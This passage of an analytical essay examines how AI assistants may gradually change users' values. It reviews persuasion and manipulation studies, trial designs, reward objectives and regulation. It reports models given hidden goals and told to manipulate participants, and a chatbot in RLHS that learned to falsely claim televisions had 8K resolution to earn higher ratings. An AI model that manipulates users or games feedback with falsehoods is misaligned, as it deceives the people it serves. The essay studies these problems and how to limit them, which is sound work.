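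These results are evidence against a simple forecast that every more capable model will be much more persuasive. They give little reason to rule out a sudden change, because companies have since released far stronger models and nobody has tested an AI that can produce moral arguments beyond human understanding. The experiments also measured opinions on policy, mostly right after a conversation, and they can't test Dai's argument about new powers and temptations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that human psychology may limit how far people can be persuaded, and that few people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a machine. The second limit offers less protection to people who already bring their own moral questions to an assistant.

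## Measuring and limiting the influence

Tests of persuasion usually measure what people think about a policy after one conversation. No experiment seems to have followed people's values through months of ordinary use, so nobody knows how much AI systems influence them. Without such a measurement, developers also can't tell whether their attempts to limit that influence work.

### A study that could detect a change in values

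Researchers could randomly assign several thousand adults to three groups for a year. One group would use an ordinary assistant, another would use a version trained to give less prominence to pay and status, and the third would go without AI. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether using an assistant changes people's values at all, though some people in the third group would probably use AI anyway. Comparing the first two groups with each other would show whether the assistant's design matters.

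The Portrait Values Questionnaire, one of the most established measures of values, contains 57 short portraits of people. Participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. People who see the same portraits repeatedly may remember their answers, so Rahman and colleagues divided the questionnaire into three forms of 19 portraits. When 100 people completed all three, each form's scores for broad groups of values correlated at 0.88 or higher with the full questionnaire's.

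Rahman and colleagues warn that answers given straight after a conversation may reflect whatever the conversation brought to mind. Participants in the year-long trial should therefore answer every few months, on days when they haven't used the assistant, and again some time after the trial ends. The researchers should also measure how much participants vary, as well as the average. By the last task of Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the average shift had faded, but people who had talked to an AI varied less than the control group in how pronounced their priorities were.

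People can also describe themselves as ambitious without acting on it, so the trial needs to measure behaviour, such as which jobs participants apply for and how they divide real money between themselves and a charity. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that could help. It detects when someone seems to have acted on an assistant's advice, such as when a booking confirmation follows a conversation about travel. It keeps browsing records on the person's own computer and asks permission before sharing any part of them.

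Finally, the researchers would tell participants what had probably changed them and ask whether they endorse the result. The change itself may have produced their approval, so participants should also write down at the start which kinds of influence they would accept, and the researchers could then compare the two answers. Even so, a trial can only show that an assistant changed a group on average, not that a particular participant would have kept her old priorities without it.

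### Why short studies would miss a small change

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 per cent level of significance. For a simple comparison of two groups, this requires approximately:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, one standard deviation was 0.837 points on the measure of personal interests versus concern for others. If using an assistant for a year shifted people by a tenth of that, or about 0.08 points, nobody would notice the change in a friend, but the share of people above the old average would rise from 50 to 54 per cent.

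If the shift builds up at a steady rate, a shorter study needs far more people:

| Length of study | Difference by the end, in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Three months | 0.025 | about 25,000 |
| Four weeks | 0.0077 | about 265,000 |

If scores at the start and end of the year correlate at 0.7, adjusting for starting scores would reduce the one-year study's required sample to about 800 people per group. But many participants would drop out. Only 37 per cent of the original sample stayed in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 2,160 people per group. A simple comparison with 50 people per group, the size Rahman and colleagues used, would detect the shift about 8 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent rate of false alarms.

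Short studies can also make a temporary change look lasting. Rahman and colleagues found an immediate shift four to five times as large as the one in this example, but it had mostly disappeared by the next task.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Companies need tests that they can finish before releasing a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind used on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The test separately measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often they change their minds.

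Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many of the participants who began on the side opposite the one being promoted switched to it.

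| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On health, only the version told to manipulate did better than the cards. When participants then had chances to act, 52 per cent of those who had read cards in the finance task put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 60 and 62 per cent of those who had talked to the two versions of the AI. Willingness to give up money for a cause or a supplement did not differ significantly between conditions.

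Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and disparaging an outside group with more, but these are only correlations.

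The effect of manipulation is hard to isolate by comparing conversations with cards, because a conversation also lets people ask questions and get relevant facts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of changed minds includes legitimate persuasion. Some cards were also more convincing than others, and the most convincing were those in the health task, which were presented as reviews from a focus group. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so findings about values in one country might not apply elsewhere.

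The test has a more basic limit as a check for value change, because it gives the model a goal and measures opinions within one session. The furniture designer's assistant had no hidden goal, and its accurate salary comparisons would not count as any of the eight tactics. It could pass the test and still change the designer's priorities over a year.

### Shorter and longer horizons

Developers could try to prevent such changes by altering what training rewards. For example, they might shorten the optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead training counts the consequences of an action. The system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories earned more reward only from the third step, so a shorter horizon might remove the incentive to convert him.

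Carroll and colleagues identify two benefits of shortening the horizon over which a system is trained to maximize reward. The system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if training covers only five, and a short horizon may leave too little time for influence to increase the system's reward. However, it can hide the harm that influence does later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose sensational headlines, even if they eventually make readers distrust it. A longer horizon would include the loss of those readers, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait. No single length is safe for every kind of influence, and a system that can't plan ahead is also worse at jobs such as teaching.

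### The preferences a person would have had without the AI

Another approach uses the preferences a person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Developers could score the system's actions by those preferences, or require it not to alter how the person's preferences develop. Unlike preferences recorded on the first day, this baseline changes as the person learns and grows older.

Nobody can observe this baseline directly. The year-long trial could provide an average for people who went without the product, but it could not show how one particular user would have changed without it. For some products it is also unclear what doing nothing means, because an assistant that refuses to answer a question may still influence the person who asked.

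Even a perfect estimate of what a person would have wanted without the AI would have drawbacks. An AI scored by that baseline would still push Derek into a poet's life, which he would hate, because without the AI he would have gone on longing for it. Requiring no change from the baseline would rule out a good tutor, whose purpose is to make a pupil more interested in a subject.

### Eight objectives and their failures

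Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table applies each objective over ten steps to Bob and to Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Their cases make a useful test because they have the same numbers but seem to need opposite treatment.

| Objective | What it rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each moment | Converts Bob, nudges Diana |
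| Final reward | Approval of everything by the person at the end | Converts Bob, nudges Diana |
| Initial reward | Approval of everything by the person at the start | Leaves both alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the person they would have become without the AI | Leaves both alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Approval at each moment, with no change to how preferences develop | Leaves both alone |
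| Myopic reward | Approval of the next action only | Leaves both alone |
| Privileged reward | Approval by whichever version of the person the developer considers right | Depends on the developer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Actions that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves both alone |

An objective that leads the AI to leave Bob alone can still be unsafe in other cases. Optimizing initial reward can keep people as they are, optimizing myopic reward can favour clickbait, and the first four objectives can all encourage influence that people would reject.

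ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: no version of the person would prefer that the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. A tutor might pass if both the bored pupil and the keen pupil she could become would prefer the lessons to having no tutor. But the tired Diana would rather not be bothered, which is enough to rule out the trainer. In many situations, inaction may be the only policy that passes.

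Privileged reward can give the desired result in both cases, but only if a developer decides to trust the original Bob and the energetic Diana. The formula doesn't determine which version of a person to trust, and it can still give a bad result if the developer trusts an ambition like Derek's.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They show this with small invented examples, which prove that an objective can fail but don't measure how often it would fail in a real product. They have not proved that every possible objective must fail. Their model can't directly express a person's wish about how their own preferences should change, and such a wish might distinguish Bob from Diana. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory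 of how to treat someone who is changing.

### Asking users later

Developers can also change when they ask for feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the data on "Love" reactions included up to ten turns of earlier conversation but nothing about what the user did next. *Position* (2026) argues that commercial goals such as keeping users engaged reinforce this focus on immediate reactions, and that long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

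Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to base feedback on outcomes without waiting for them. They trained small chatbots to advise simulated customers on products such as televisions. With immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase before the customer rated the advice, and both ratings and real value improved. The simulation did not rely on what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot could not raise its score by making false promises. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and greater satisfaction in a study with human participants.

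Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected delayed judgements from real users. Over two weeks, their extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people and obtained follow-up ratings for 71 of the conversations. When people changed their trust rating for an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the result fits the idea that immediate ratings of an assistant are too favourable.

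Delayed feedback works best when people still want what they wanted before. A customer who asked for 8K resolution can later see that the television lacks it. If the assistant had persuaded him to stop caring about picture quality, he would be satisfied both at the time and a month later. Liang and colleagues' method assumes the customer's preferences stay fixed, so it can correct false expectations but cannot detect changed values.

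A company could also measure users' values with questionnaires and penalise the assistant during training for any change, but the assistant might then learn to influence the answers. It would be safer to keep some long-term measurements out of training and use them only as an independent check.

### A limit on total influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should improve people's well-being within limits on how it changes them. They suggest five:

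- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals and deeper commitments.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves someone's preferences from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making factual errors worse when those errors shape what people want.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

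The designer's case shows why they need more than one requirement. She believes nothing false about her trade and approves of her new priorities, so she meets the requirements for accurate beliefs and endorsement. Her priorities may also be consistent with one another. The change could still violate the requirement for bounded influence, because that requirement doesn't depend on the assistant's purpose or her approval.

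The proposal calculates the gap between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline at each point in time. It then sets two limits:

- the sum of all the gaps must be no more than B;
- each gap must be no more than δ.

Suppose an assistant widens the gap by 0.01 points a month on a six-point scale of values, so that the gap is 0.01 in the first month, 0.02 in the second, and so on. If B, the limit on the running total, is 0.5, the total exceeds it in the tenth month, when it reaches 0.55, although the gap that month is only 0.1. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their definition limits the size of the gap at each moment, so it would allow a sudden change that stayed within that limit.

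Present questionnaires are too imprecise to apply this limit to one user. The 19-portrait forms had an average reliability of 0.76, which implies a typical error of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 points, in one person's score. That error is too large to detect a gap of 0.1. A company could enforce the limit for large groups, but the group average would not show that an assistant had made some users more ambitious and others less so.

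Kanwal and Tran describe the proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure the gap, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. For an AI tutor, they suggest a human tutor might be a fairer comparison than no tutor. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant that remembers a user for years would face stricter requirements than a tool someone uses once.

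### What rules against manipulation would catch

Akbulut and colleagues report that several developers mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Google DeepMind published results from its manipulation tests in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

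A rule against manipulation could stop an assistant from inventing a deadline or making someone feel guilty for hesitating, but it would be less useful against slow, unintended change. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as involving a deliberate attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, and the designer's assistant only answered her questions. A broader rule, such as respecting users' autonomy, might cover her case in principle. But if each answer is reasonable, a model or reviewer looking at one conversation at a time has nothing to correct.

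The law has a similar gap. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's weaknesses only when these cause, or would probably cause, serious harm. They add that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Focusing on outcomes can help when nobody at a company meant to influence users, because a regulator can look at what happened to them. However, a comparison of salaries is neither subliminal nor an obvious exploitation of weakness. A regulator would also struggle to show significant harm to someone who earns more, feels well and approves of the change. If millions of people changed slightly, society might be harmed even if no individual had much to complain about. Akbulut and colleagues test for less serious harms than the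 law describes, partly because small effects on individuals may add up.

Requiring companies to look for such changes might therefore achieve more than widening the ban. Providers of the most widely used assistants could run long trials with independent researchers and publish the results, including results for groups whose values moved in opposite directions. The trials would not settle which changes are harmful, but regulators could learn about changes without relying on complaints, which people who are happy with their new values are unlikely to make.

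### Whether limiting influence is paternalistic

A critic could say that such protections treat adults as children, and that if the designer likes her new priorities, neither a company nor a government has the right to protect her old ones.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that supports the critic. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order a burger. If it refuses, it puts her earlier wishes above her current ones. A general policy of protecting people's original values would put many users in Alice's position, usually without their asking for it.

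Limits on an assistant's influence can leave the user free to change in other ways. The designer could still become more ambitious by talking to colleagues, reading about business or deciding that she is tired of being poor. Without such limits, assistants still would not be neutral, because developers already choose what to reward in training and which answers to keep. In Rahman and colleagues' study, even assistants instructed to stay neutral shifted participants' priorities.

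The objection is stronger against limits that treat all influence alike. Someone who changes her mind about animals after hearing a sound argument may move as far from her baseline as someone an assistant has worn down, so a strict limit would discourage both changes. It could also protect preferences that grew out of addiction or discrimination, and Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in such cases. Schools and public health campaigns change what people want on purpose, and few people object to all of them. But developers who make exceptions for good influence have to decide what is good for their users, which is more paternalistic than applying a uniform limit.

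Letting users choose would avoid some of this. Diana could ask her trainer to push her for three months, and it would then stop unless she renewed the request. The designer could ask for arguments in favour of ambition and know that she was getting them. Influence would not count towards the limit if the person had requested it in advance, could see it and could end it. Such permission is weaker evidence of what the person wants if an assistant has spent a year encouraging them to give it, so users should give it early and it should expire.

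Publishing the results of long trials is the least restrictive option. A notice that an assistant tends to make its users more concerned with status would let them decide whether to keep using it, although warnings about biased writing suggestions did not protect people from their influence. The case for a binding limit would be stronger with evidence that an assistant was causing a lasting change that its users had not asked for and could not see.
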